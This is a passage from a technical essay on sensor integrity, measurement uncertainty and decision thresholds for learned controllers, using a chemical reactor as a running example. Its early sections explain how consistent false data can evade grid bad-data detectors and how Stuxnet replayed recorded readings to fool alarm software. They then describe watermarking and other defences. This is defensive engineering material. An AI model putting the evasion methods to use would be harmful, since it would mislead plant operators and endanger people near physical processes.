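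A printed pattern can cause an error in the software that interprets a camera image even when the image itself is accurate. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that such changes to the scene bypass digital defences and can keep working after software updates.

This limit is more serious for some sensors than for others. Someone would need access to the vessel to distort the reading of a thermometer in a locked reactor hall, but anyone on the pavement can hold something up in front of a robotaxi's camera. Satellite navigation is a partial exception because its signals, unlike light reflected from a wall, have a sender who could sign them. Even so, a delayed copy of a genuine signal could still cause a false reading.

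### What consistency checks can miss

Only evidence from outside the device can show that a correctly signed reading is false. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot whose camera indicates a sudden change of speed while its inertial sensor registers no acceleration. Software that allows for noise and timing can flag the conflict and switch to a safe fallback.

This works only if enough of the other sensors are trustworthy, and they may be less independent than they seem. LiDAR software, for instance, corrects each scan for the vehicle's movement. Feng and colleagues cite work in which a false position or path disrupted this correction, so the software missed objects or misplaced them.

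Power grids show the limits of consistency checks most precisely. A control centre estimates the state of its grid, such as the voltage angle at each substation, from more meters than it needs. Software finds the state that best fits all the readings and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch is too large. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved that some errors leave the mismatch unchanged, although engineers had assumed that bad readings would usually increase it.

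Let *z* be the list of readings and *x* the state. In the simplified linear model that the proof uses, a matrix *H* converts any state into the readings it should produce. If *x̂* is the best-fitting state, the mismatch is the size of *z* − *Hx̂*. Now suppose the readings contain extra errors equal to *Hc*, where *c* is any false change in the state. The best-fitting state moves by exactly *c*, so the difference becomes

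(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is the same as before. If the correct readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is.

In the reactor's cooling system, for example, a main pipe carries 8 kilograms of water a second and splits into two branches that carry 4 each. Software checks that the main flow equals the sum of the branches. If an error adds 2 to one branch's reading, the check finds a discrepancy of 2. If errors add 2 to the readings for both that branch and the main pipe, the meters read 10, 6 and 4, and the check finds no discrepancy because the errors cancel. If the water warms by 5 °C, the controller then calculates 210 kilowatts of cooling, while the real figure is 168. Comparing the thermometers with each other doesn't reveal their shared calibration error for the same reason.

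With *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, someone who can alter more than *m* − *n* meters can always find errors that keep the readings consistent. For the cooling water, *m* is 3 and *n* is 2, so altering any two meters is enough, but a false reading from only one always upsets the balance. In a large grid, far fewer meters may be enough, because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby quantities. In simulations of a test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter usually had to alter only 10 meters to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

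The attack is harder in practice. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain that the attacker needs the grid's current configuration, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres. Many meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is also inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. A learned controller acting without an operator would lack this last safeguard.

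*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect errors that are consistent with one another. A basic set is the smallest group of meter readings from which software could still calculate the whole state. If the protected readings determine the whole state, any false state contradicts at least one of them. If they leave part of the state undetermined, consistent errors in that part can go undetected.

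For the cooling water, protecting the main meter and one branch meter is enough, because the third flow can be calculated from the other two. If only one meter is protected, the other two can both be wrong and still be consistent with it. The test grid would need about 300 protected meters, roughly a quarter of the total. Each protected meter needs physical security as well as a signature, since someone could cause the meter itself to misread. Small errors may still pass, because the test allows some mismatch for noise.

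### Replayed readings and an added signal

A recording of genuine readings also passes most consistency checks. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes how Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment facility, drove centrifuges at speeds that tore them apart. Before each attack, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then played them in a loop during the attack to deceive the alarm software and the control room. If each signed reading includes a counter or a challenge from the controller, the controller can reject a recording inserted between it and the sensor, but not one that enters before the device signs.

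A monitor that compares each reading with a Kalman filter's prediction may fail to detect a replay of recorded readings. According to *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of defences by Liu, Mo and Johansson, this depends on whether the combined filter and controller are stable in a particular mathematical sense. The recorded values may differ from the prediction at first, but the filter corrects its estimate towards them. If the combined system is stable, the initial difference dies away and alarms become no more frequent than usual. If not, the difference grows and the monitor detects the replay.

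In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, now called a physical watermark, to the control commands and checking whether the sensor readings respond to it. This check can expose a replayed recording of old readings, which contains the response to earlier commands but not to the current ones.

Suppose the reactor's controller randomly raises or lowers the cooling a little each second. For simplicity, assume that this shifts only the next reading, by 0.2 °C in a known direction, and that each reading has random noise of 1 °C. The shift is too small to detect reliably in one reading, so the software multiplies each deviation from the normal prediction by +1 or −1, depending on the expected direction, and averages the results. Over 400 readings, the noise in the average falls to 1/√400, or 0.05 °C. The average is near 0.2 °C for live readings and near zero for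 recorded ones. With a threshold of 0.1 °C, the software would mistake live readings for a recording about once in 44 tests, and miss a recording equally often.

But 400 seconds is far too long for a reactor that can run away in 16 seconds. A signal ten times as strong would need only four readings, but it would shift the temperature by 2 °C each time, a quarter of the margin between 182 °C and the limit. The temperature of a large vessel probably couldn't change that fast. A watermark is therefore more useful for detecting a long replay than for preventing a sudden accident.

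The signal also makes control worse when there is no attack. Liu, Mo and Johansson give the extra cost for a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. With one control input, it is

(*v* + *b*²*s*) × *q*,

where *q* is the variance of the added signal, *v* the weight on control effort, *b* the effect of the input on the process, and *s* the weight on the later consequences of a deviation. The cost is proportional to the variance, so a signal ten times as strong costs a hundred times as much. A designer can set a limit on this cost and choose the signal that is easiest to detect within it.

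Some other designs add the signal only at intervals. Others mark the sensor's output and remove the mark at the controller, which doesn't disturb the process but needs extra equipment or software at the sensor. *Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024) builds the signal from a randomly delayed copy of the estimated state and applies it to a temperature control example.

A watermark can expose other false values as well as recordings. Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a sensor that deliberately sends false values in a linear system with one input and one output. If the actuator adds a random watermark that the sensor doesn't know, the sensor can't distort its readings significantly without being detected. The same test could reveal a frozen sensor or a forgotten forced value, but not a realistic simulation, which would respond to the watermark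 too.

The signal must be kept secret from the attacker. Stuxnet had taken over the computers that controlled the centrifuges, so it could have read any signal generated there. The signal should therefore come from a separate device near the valve, and the check should also run outside the controller. Most designs also need an accurate model of the plant. Liu, Mo and Johansson report that the basic scheme fails against some attackers who exploit the physical process as well as the network. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss a further "moving-target" defence, which deliberately varies the system's dynamics.

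### Old devices, keys and delay

Many plants can't sign readings at the sensor, because a current of 4 to 20 milliamperes can't carry a signature and older transmitters have no keys. A signing unit beside the input card can show which current reached the card, but it leaves the transmitter and the cable unprotected. These plants can guard the cable physically and replace the transmitters that matter most.

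Keys need continuous maintenance. If each of a plant's 5,000 sensors has its own key and a certificate that lasts two years, staff or software must renew about seven certificates a day. An expired certificate can make the controller reject good readings. Giving every sensor the same key reduces the work, but someone who extracts it from one discarded transmitter can forge readings from every sensor. Feng and colleagues describe keys derived from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, which make each device's secret unique. The plant still has to register every replacement device, including any installed overnight, and keep old public keys to check archived readings.

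A small processor may need from a few milliseconds to a few hundred to produce a signature. That delay hardly matters for a thermometer that reports once a second, but a robot joint controlled 1,000 times a second has only one millisecond per cycle. Message authentication codes are much faster to compute, so a device can attach one to each live reading and sign a fingerprint of the whole batch once a minute for the archive. Adding a 64-byte signature to each of the plant's 432 million daily readings would increase its data from about 10 to 38 gigabytes a day, compared with about 17 for 16-byte codes.

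### Matching the checks to the risk

Not every value needs every check. *An Impact Aware Defense against Stuxnet* criticises schemes that make all messages equally hard to forge, since some false messages would do far more damage than others. For the reactor, a reasonable division would be:

| Use of the value | Checks | Response to a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Display or routine report | Protected link and timestamp | Show the value as unverified |
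| Adjustment that the controller can reverse, such as a small change in feed | Authentication code on each reading, freshness limit and comparison with other sensors | Use another sensor or reduce the feed |
| Irreversible action, or continued operation near the limit | The same checks, plus device signature, attestation and an independent sensor of another type | Use an independent protection system and reduce the feed |

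A failed check leaves the temperature unknown. If a reading of 191 °C arrives with an invalid signature, the software shouldn't ignore it and continue as if the reactor were cool. Reducing the feed does little harm and gives the controller time to check another thermometer. But anyone who can corrupt signatures can repeatedly reduce production this way, so staff have to investigate repeated failures.

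The trip that quenches the reactor should have its own thermometer and wiring, so that an expired certificate or a slow network can't delay it. In a closed plant with a limited budget, the independent thermometer should probably come before signatures, because sensor and installation faults are likely to be more common there than forged messages. A controller that accepts readings over a public network needs authentication and freshness checks from the start.

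## Calculating the uncertainty of what the system acts on

A temperature reading can pass every authenticity check and still be wrong by a degree or more. Before the controller compares the reading with the 190 °C limit, software has to estimate the likely error, which depends on what happened to the reading after it left the thermometer.

### The law of propagation of uncertainty

The standard method comes from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, which JCGM (2008) publishes. JCGM (2023), an introduction to the whole set of guidance documents, still lists it. For a result *y* that software calculates from inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the law is

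*u*²(*y*) = Σ *c*ᵢ² *u*²(*x*ᵢ) + 2 Σ *c*ᵢ *c*ⱼ *u*(*x*ᵢ) *u*(*x*ⱼ) *r*ᵢⱼ.

The first sum covers every input and the second every pair of inputs. The symbols mean the following:

- *u*(*x*ᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of input *i*, and *u*(*y*) is that of the result.
- *c*ᵢ, the sensitivity coefficient, is the change in *y* when *x*ᵢ rises by one unit.
- *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of two inputs. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.
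- *u*(*x*ᵢ) *u*(*x*ⱼ) *r*ᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two inputs, so the second sum is called the covariance term.

JCGM describes a numerical method for finding a program's sensitivities without knowing the formula inside it. The program is run once with one input raised by its standard uncertainty and once with that input lowered by the same amount. Half the difference between the two results is *c*ᵢ *u*(*x*ᵢ), the input's sensitivity coefficient multiplied by its standard uncertainty. The method works on a learned model as well as on an equation.

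Each of the reactor's thermometers has a standard uncertainty of 1.0 °C, made up of an independent error of 0.8 °C and a shared calibration error of 0.6 °C. The correlation between any two is therefore 0.6² / (1.0 × 1.0) = 0.36. In the mean of three, each sensitivity is 1/3, so

*u*² = 3 × (1/9) × 1.0² + 2 × 3 × (1/9) × 0.36 = 0.333 + 0.240 = 0.573,

and the standard uncertainty is 0.76 °C. Splitting the error into its two parts gives the same figure more quickly, as √(0.8²/3 + 0.6²). Software that treats all the error as independent leaves out the covariance term and gets √0.333, or 0.58 °C, which is too small. With 100 thermometers the same mistake would give 0.10 °C, while the true figure could never fall below the shared 0.6 °C.

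JCGM gives a more extreme example. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, then connects them in series. The total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm because the standard's error shifts all ten values in the same direction, but the formula for independent errors gives 0.32 ohms.

These differences matter near a limit. Suppose the mean is 187 °C, the errors follow a normal distribution, and there is no other evidence about the temperature. With an uncertainty of 0.76 °C, the chance that the liquid is above 190 °C is about 1 in 27,000. With the false uncertainty of 0.58 °C, the chance appears to be about 1 in 10 million. JCGM warns that probabilities close to certainty are usually uncertain because the extremes of the distribution are poorly known. Both figures are therefore reliable only as rough magnitudes.

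### Unmarked copies

Now suppose that the links to thermometers 2 and 3 fail, and a gateway fills both places with thermometer 1's reading. The controller still receives three values of 187 °C. Their errors are identical, so every correlation is 1 and the law gives

*u*² = 3 × (1/9) + 2 × 3 × (1/9) × 1 = 1.

The standard uncertainty of the mean is 1.0 °C, the same as for one thermometer. If nothing marks the copies, the software still calculates 0.76 °C, an error that comes entirely from the missing provenance and not from the arithmetic. The chance that the liquid is above 190 °C is now about 1 in 740, about 36 times what the software would report.

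JCGM suggests a way to keep track of correlated inputs, which is to treat the shared cause as an input of its own. For the reactor, the calibration error enters once, and each original reading enters with the total weight it has in the result:

*u*² = 0.6² + 0.8² × (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃²).

| Values that the software averages | Weights of the original readings | Standard uncertainty (°C) |
|---|---|---|
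| Thermometers 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.76 |
| Thermometer 1 twice and thermometer 2 once | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.85 |
| Thermometer 1 three times | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

To fill in the weights, the software must trace each value to its original reading. A device identity and a message counter are enough to trace plain copies. The software could then also drop the duplicate in the second row, and the mean of the two real readings would have an uncertainty of 0.82 °C.

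Without a record of where the readings came from, exact agreement suggests that they may be copies of one reading. If the thermometers report to a tenth of a degree, three working ones should show the same number only about once in 700 readings. Copies will no longer match exactly if a program adds a different offset to each one or converts each with slightly different settings.

### How each alteration changes the uncertainty

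A held value grows less certain with age. Suppose the liquid's temperature typically changes by 0.3 °C a second, but nobody knows whether it is rising or falling. After *t* seconds the standard uncertainty is √(1.0² + (0.3*t*)²), which is 1.6 °C after 4 seconds, 2.6 °C after 8 and 9.1 °C after 30. The age limit on held values uses the fastest plausible rate instead, because it is meant to exclude the worst case.

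Filtering a value reduces its noise but adds a lag error. A 20-second low-pass filter reduces the 0.8 °C error to about 0.13 °C if all of that error varies from reading to reading. If the liquid has been heating or cooling steadily at the same typical rate of 0.3 °C a second, the lag adds a typical error of 6 °C. The filtered reading is then about six times less certain than the original, although it looks much steadier.

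When the rate of change is known, correcting the value is better than widening its uncertainty. JCGM advises against leaving a known systematic error in a result and enlarging the stated uncertainty to cover it. The ten-second average in the provenance record was 181.25 °C when the liquid was at 186.5 °C, because damping, averaging and the hold together made the average 10.5 seconds old in effect. If the software calculates from the feed and cooling that the liquid is heating by 0.5 °C a second, give or take 0.1, it should add 10.5 × 0.5 = 5.25 °C. The uncertainty in the rate contributes 10.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 °C. Combined with the thermometer's own 1.0 °C, which averaging may not have reduced, this gives an uncertainty of about 1.5 °C, the entry that the record left blank.

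The uncertainty of an imputed value includes the spread of the imputation, which can be estimated by multiple imputation or from the scatter of a regression. In the earlier regression example, the scatter was 1.3 °C. If the engineer measured it against the reactor's thermometers, it doesn't include their shared calibration error of 0.6 °C, so the total uncertainty is √(1.3² + 0.6²), or 1.4 °C. The imputed value is also correlated with every reading used to calculate it, and the covariance term has to include this correlation.

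A clamped reading of 200 °C is only a lower bound, which a standard uncertainty cannot express. When both bounds are known and nothing favours any value between them, JCGM takes the midpoint as the estimate and half the width divided by √3 as its standard uncertainty. This method suits a deadband, where a margin of 0.5 °C adds a standard uncertainty of 0.29 °C while the link works. For the clamped temperature, an engineer would have to invent an upper bound, and the result would depend mostly on it, so it is better to pass on the lower bound itself. Forced, default and simulated values do not come from a measurement, so they have no uncertainty to calculate.

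Estimating uncertainty from a signal's recent scatter gives wrong results for most altered or inferred values. A held value has no scatter, so a program using this method would calculate its uncertainty as zero. A filtered value has too little scatter, so the program would underestimate its uncertainty. The estimate is rough even for live readings. According to JCGM, a standard deviation from ten independent readings is itself uncertain by about 24 per cent.

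### When simulation has to replace the formula

The law treats the calculation as a straight line near the current values, so it can fail if the slope changes close to those values. Suppose part of the reactor's software calculates how far the temperature exceeds 188 °C and returns zero below that. At a reading of 187 °C, the result is zero and a small change in the reading does not alter it, so the sensitivity is zero. The law therefore gives a standard uncertainty of zero, although there is a 16 per cent chance that the liquid is above 188 °C.

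A supplement to the Guide, also by JCGM (2008), sets out a simulation method for such cases, known as Monte Carlo:

1. Describe each input by a probability distribution, with a joint distribution for inputs whose errors are related.
2. Draw one possible value for every input at random.
3. Run the whole calculation on those values and keep the result.
4. Repeat many times. The average of the results is the estimate, their standard deviation is its standard uncertainty, and their spread also shows any lopsided shape.

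In the example, the average excess over 188 °C is 0.08 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.26 °C. Most draws give zero, and a few give a degree or more. JCGM's supplement recommends simulation when a straight line approximates the calculation poorly, when the result's distribution is far from normal (for instance, lopsided), or when the model is too complicated to differentiate. The formula remains the main method wherever comparison with simulation shows that it works.

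Estimating the chance of a rare outcome takes many draws. If the chance of exceeding the limit is 1 in 740, a thousand draws will contain one or two cases on average, and estimating the chance to within 10 per cent takes about 74,000. A controller that must act quickly may have to run such simulations in advance and store the results.

Simulation doesn't correct a wrong assumption about which errors are related. *Single vs. Multiple Branches in DeepONet and S-DeepONet* (2025) tests a trained network by adding random errors to its inputs, independently for each input and time step. That is reasonable for separate live measurements. But if a network averages ten readings and all ten are copies of one held reading, this method gives an uncertainty of 0.32 °C when it should be 1.0 °C, plus whatever the reading's age adds. The software has to draw one error for each original reading and apply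 it to every copy.

### A model's confidence and its inputs' uncertainty

Many learned models report a confidence with each output, but it usually reflects uncertainty in the model and not in the inputs. Engineers often calculate it with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks give similar answers where training data is plentiful and tend to differ where it is scarce, so the spread of their answers indicates how well the training data determines the output for a given set of inputs.

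Suppose ten networks each predict the reactor's temperature a few seconds ahead. The thermometer's link failed 20 seconds ago, so all ten still receive its last reading, 182 °C, although the liquid is now at 192 °C. Their predictions differ by only 0.2 °C because they learned from thousands of examples near 182 °C. If each degree of input error shifts a prediction by one degree, the 20-second-old reading alone makes each prediction uncertain by 6.1 °C. More training data would reduce the 0.2 °C but not the 6.1 °C.

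The ensemble may show high uncertainty when given a fail-safe default of 250 °C, because its networks were not trained on examples near that value and their outputs may differ widely. This check is most likely to miss a wrong value when the value is plausible, as held and copied values usually are.

Bayesian neural networks assign probabilities to their internal parameters and average the resulting predictions. Here too, the input's uncertainty is usually left out. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) points out that the standard calculation treats the input as exactly known. A system needs to account for uncertainty from both the model and the input. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the ensemble's 0.2 °C and the input's 6.1 °C combine to about 6.1 °C.

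### Google's cooling controller

Google's system for cooling data centres is an early industrial case of a learned controller that used a confidence estimate. From 2016 it recommended settings to the operators, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that these saved around 40 per cent of the cooling energy. In August 2018 Google announced that the system controlled the cooling directly at several sites. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports an average saving of around 30 per cent under direct control, within deliberately narrowed operating limits.

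Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It calculated its confidence that each action was good and discarded those with low confidence. The chosen action then had to satisfy two sets of safety limits, one in the cloud and one in the local control system, and operators could return to the conventional controller at any time. Gasparik and colleagues describe a confidence for each action but not an uncertainty for each sensor reading.

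A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives the mathematics for a closely related controller. Luo and colleagues tested the controller for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It used about 9 per cent less energy than the existing rule-based controller at one site and about 13 per cent less at the other.

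Ten networks predicted the energy use and 24 quantities with limits, such as water temperatures, for each of up to 100,000 candidate actions. The controller discarded an action if the average of the ten predictions plus their standard deviation (the spread) exceeded a limit. With a limit of 45 °F, for example, an average prediction of 44.5 °F would pass if the spread was 0.3 °F and fail if it was 0.6 °F. From the remaining actions, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus spread. About 5 per cent of the time, it instead favoured actions with a large spread to learn from them. One standard deviation is a small margin, but the plant could tolerate minor violations because a building that is slightly too warm for a while is easy to correct.

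The networks received each sensor reading as a plain number, so the spread measured only how much the networks disagreed. People and separate checks dealt with bad data. Before training, Luo and colleagues found missing readings, impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and mismatched units. They recalculated some values, inferred others from related measurements, and dropped what they couldn't repair. During operation, automatic checks caught many problems. If a sensor had no reading in the current five minutes, the software used an earlier one from a set look-back period (a held value). The published algorithm doesn't increase the spread when this happens. Staff noticed some other faults only by watching the controller closely or after the plant had automatically switched it off.

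In one sensor fault, the thermometer inside a chiller at times read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to correct for the difference by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F on the main thermometer. But it couldn't determine from the data which thermometer was right. If the main one was reading low, the water was really at 47 °F.

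The learned correction also depends on the fault staying the same. Luo and colleagues show a chiller thermometer whose readings jumped when someone recalibrated it. After such a recalibration, a setting of 47 °F would deliver warmer water than before. The engineers retrained the networks daily, but each day added only about 300 examples to the roughly 10,000 from each earlier month, so the predictions of all ten networks would probably keep reflecting the old offset for some time. With a record of the calibration date, the engineers would know about the change immediately.

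If no action passed the checks, or if the controller broke a limit by more than the permitted amount, the rule-based controller took over again. This is a good fallback for cooling water because the rule-based controller was already running safely.

The later evidence is narrower than the early publicity might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the building tests as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that establishes it. However, Luo's team, which included engineers from DeepMind and Google, calls its core reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the data-centre one, so the doubt is partly about how much proof to require. Either way, the published savings measure average efficiency and are weak evidence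 of how the controllers would perform with altered readings.

### Carrying input uncertainty through a network

Recent methods apply the propagation law to the network itself. Adams and Venturi calculate the uncertainty of the outputs as *J*Σ*J*ᵀ. *J* is a table of each output's sensitivity to each input and internal parameter, Σ is a table of the variances and covariances of those inputs and parameters, and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. For one output, this is the law from the Guide with the parameters treated as extra inputs, so the result combines the input's uncertainty with the model's.

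Each unit in their networks has a response that is a straight line with one bend. The calculation is exact if no plausible error pushes a unit past its bend, and they report that it is often accurate even when fairly large errors do. It can fail when, for example, a unit that bends at 188 °C receives 187 ± 1 °C.

The method also applies to sequence models that fill a long gap by using their own earlier predictions as input. If each step multiplies the error by 1.2, an initial error of 1.0 °C grows to 6.2 °C after ten steps. Adams and Venturi found that describing the uncertainty with a single normal distribution became unstable over long runs, so they tracked a set of sample states instead. They tested this on two standard chaotic equations, not on data from a plant.

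*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) derives exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output when the network has one hidden layer and its inputs follow a joint normal distribution. These formulas don't need the straight-line approximation. For the single unit above, they give the same 0.08 and 0.26 °C as the simulation. Thompson and McCrory tested the method on a small network that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries. For 40 test samples, the simulated results approached the exact ones as the number of draws increased. The method treats the trained network as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from training. Deeper networks would need approximations.

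Both methods depend on the table of input variances and covariances. If two of the reactor's three values are unmarked copies, their true correlation is 1, and an engineer who enters 0.36 will get a precise but wrong result. A clamped reading doesn't fit a normal distribution, and a held value fits one only if the process is as likely to have cooled as to have heated.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't need a model of the errors. It measures how wrong a model has been on cases with known answers and uses those errors to set an interval. For a soft sensor that estimates the reactor's temperature, the basic procedure is:

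1. Collect *n* cases that played no part in training, each with a trusted temperature.
2. Calculate the size of the soft sensor's error in each case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For 90 per cent coverage, take the error in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases this is the 90th.
4. Add and subtract that error from each new estimate. If it is 2.1 °C and the estimate is 186 °C, the interval is 183.9 to 188.1 °C.

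The interval contains the true temperature at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever kind of model produced the estimate. The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so a new case is no more likely than an old one to have a large error. It also holds only on average across cases. If the reactor is in an upset 5 per cent of the time, the interval could miss the true temperature during every upset and still reach 90 per cent overall by containing it in about 95 per cent of normal cases.

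How altered readings break the guarantee depends on where they enter. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that if the "trusted" temperatures are wrong, the interval covers the noisy values at the promised rate, but covers the true values only under further conditions. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) also notes that the standard procedure no longer covers the true value at the correct rate.

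Independent noise usually makes the interval too wide. If the soft sensor's error and the noise in the trusted temperatures both have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, an interval meant to cover the true value 90 per cent of the time will cover it about 98 per cent of the time. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) starts from this wide interval and shrinks it until the estimated coverage of the true values is close to the target, but the user has to supply a model of the noise.

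The interval will be too narrow if the soft sensor and the reference used to calibrate it share an error. Suppose engineers calibrate the soft sensor against thermometers with the same 0.6 °C calibration error that affected its training data. The comparison shows only the remaining error, say 0.8 °C, while the full error is 1.0 °C. Across many plants with this problem, intervals meant to cover the true temperature 90 per cent of the time would cover it only about 81 per cent of the time. Smoothed reference readings can cause the same problem if the soft sensor has learned the lag that smoothing introduces.

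The live inputs may also differ from those in the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) allows the true values to be distributed differently in operation, as long as the measurement process is known and stays the same. In its example with normal distributions, the exact correction gives the promised coverage. An estimated correction can make coverage too high or too low, even with unlimited calibration data. Holding a sensor's last value violates the assumption that the measurement process stays the same. At 192 °C, a live thermometer reads close to 192 °C, while one that has been holding its last value for 20 seconds may still show 182 °C.

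Online versions adjust the interval during operation. One rule widens it by 0.09 °C after each interval that misses the true value and narrows it by 0.01 °C after each one that contains it, so over time about one interval in ten misses. The rule can follow gradual changes in the plant without assuming exchangeability, but the software needs correct feedback on whether each interval contained the true value. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) shows that errors in this feedback from noise, communication failures or manipulation can severely damage the result.

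Suppose the reference thermometer drops out and another program fills the gap with the soft sensor's own estimate. Every comparison then counts as a hit, so at one comparison a second the interval narrows by 0.6 °C a minute, even though nothing is measuring the liquid. Random mistakes make the interval wider than necessary. If one hit-or-miss report in twenty is wrong, the true miss rate settles at 5.6 per cent instead of 10. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) corrects the update rule for uniform random noise in the answers. The 2026 work filters or compensates for corrupted feedback, with guarantees for independent errors and for arbitrary errors with limited memory. Those guarantees may not cover an unmarked copy that lasts for hours.

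With reliable provenance, a designer can calibrate separate intervals for live, held, filtered and imputed inputs. Software can produce the calibration data by artificially holding or filtering stored live readings and comparing the results with the original readings. Each kind of input needs at least 9 cases for 90 per cent coverage and at least 999 for 99.9 per cent, and the cases must include the conditions in which the alteration really happens.

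## Deciding whether to act, wait or stop

Suppose the software estimates the temperature of the reactor's liquid at 188 °C and gives a standard uncertainty. The controller still has to choose between continuing, reducing the feed and quenching the reaction. The best choice depends on both the temperature and the consequences of each possible mistake.

### The threshold for quenching

With only two options, quenching and continuing, the comparison is short. Quenching costs 1, the value of the batch, whatever the true temperature is. Continuing costs nothing if the liquid is below 190 °C and 100 if it is above. If *p* is the chance that it is above, the expected loss from continuing is 100*p*, so quenching is cheaper when *p* is greater than 1 per cent. The general rule is to act when

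*p* > *C* / *L*,

where *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting avoids. *L* can be smaller than the full loss. If a quench stops only four runaways in five, *L* is 80 and the threshold rises to 1.25 per cent.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, *p* depends on how many standard uncertainties lie between the estimate and the limit. The mean of three working thermometers has an uncertainty of 0.76 °C, and a single thermometer has one of 1.0 °C. At an estimate of 188 °C, they lead to opposite decisions:

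| Standard uncertainty (°C) | Chance of being above 190 °C | Expected loss from continuing | Cheaper action | Quench from (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.4% | 0.4 | Continue | 188.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 2.3 | Quench | 187.7 |

If a gateway has filled two of the three inputs with unmarked copies of the third, the software uses the first row when it should use the second, so it continues at 188 °C when it should quench.

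The last column gives the temperature at which *p* reaches 1 per cent, which is 2.33 standard uncertainties below the limit. The gap between this temperature and the limit is a guard band, 1.8 °C wide in the first row and 2.3 °C in the second. The method comes from JCGM 106, which OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces. That guide is about testing whether products and instruments meet their specifications, but the arithmetic is the same.

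Without a guard band, the controller would continue at any estimate below 190 °C. When the estimate is just below that limit, the chance that the true temperature is above it is almost 50 per cent, and the expected loss is almost 50 batches. A common default is a guard band of two standard uncertainties, which, as OIML explains, limits the chance of wrongly accepting an item to 2.3 per cent, but that is still too high for the reactor. A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In the guide's example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2 per cent, officers who want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h should act only on readings of about 107 km/h or more.

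OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, so the 1 per cent risk limit comes from the reactor's costs and not from the guide. The cost estimates can be rough. If a runaway cost as much as 1,000 batches instead of 100, the quenching temperature would fall by less than 0.8 °C for a standard uncertainty of 1.0 °C. The assumption that errors are normally distributed matters much more. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, an engineer would need a guard band of about ten standard uncertainties to guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent.

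A conformal prediction interval can be used with the rule only if its coverage is high enough. If a 99 per cent interval lies entirely below the 190 °C limit, the risk of exceeding the limit is at most 1 per cent. A 90 per cent interval that ends at 189 °C isn't enough to show this, because the risk could be as high as 10 per cent.

The calculation so far uses only the reading. Suppose the reactor's past temperatures have a mean of 182 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. Combining this history with a reading of 188 ± 1.0 °C by Bayes' theorem gives an estimate of 187.4 °C and a 0.3 per cent chance of being above the limit, so the controller should continue after all. This is correct if today's batch is ordinary. But if the material is unusually reactive, the history doesn't apply, and including it would delay the quench. For a protective action, it seems safer to leave the history out unless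 someone has confirmed that conditions are normal.

The rule also covers only a single decision, but the controller makes a new one every second. Suppose the liquid is steady at 187.0 °C and the independent part of the thermometers' error changes with every reading. The mean of the three then has noise of 0.46 °C and exceeds 188.2 °C by chance about once in five minutes. A controller that quenched at the first crossing would soon ruin a good batch. The controller can instead estimate the temperature from several readings, which adds some lag, or take a reversible action first.

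### The value of waiting for a check

The controller's third option is to reduce the feed while it checks the temperature independently. OIML also mentions measuring again as a possible decision, though its guide covers only accepting and rejecting.

With an estimate of 188 °C and an uncertainty of 1.0 °C, reducing the feed costs 0.05. In 2.3 per cent of cases the check finds that the liquid is too hot, and the controller quenches at a cost of 1. The expected cost is

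0.05 + 0.023 × 1 = 0.07,

compared with 1 for quenching at once and 2.3 for continuing. With an uncertainty of 0.76 °C, where the two-option rule favoured continuing at an expected loss of 0.4, reducing the feed and checking costs only about 0.05. The check is therefore the best option in both cases, provided it is accurate and the process can wait.

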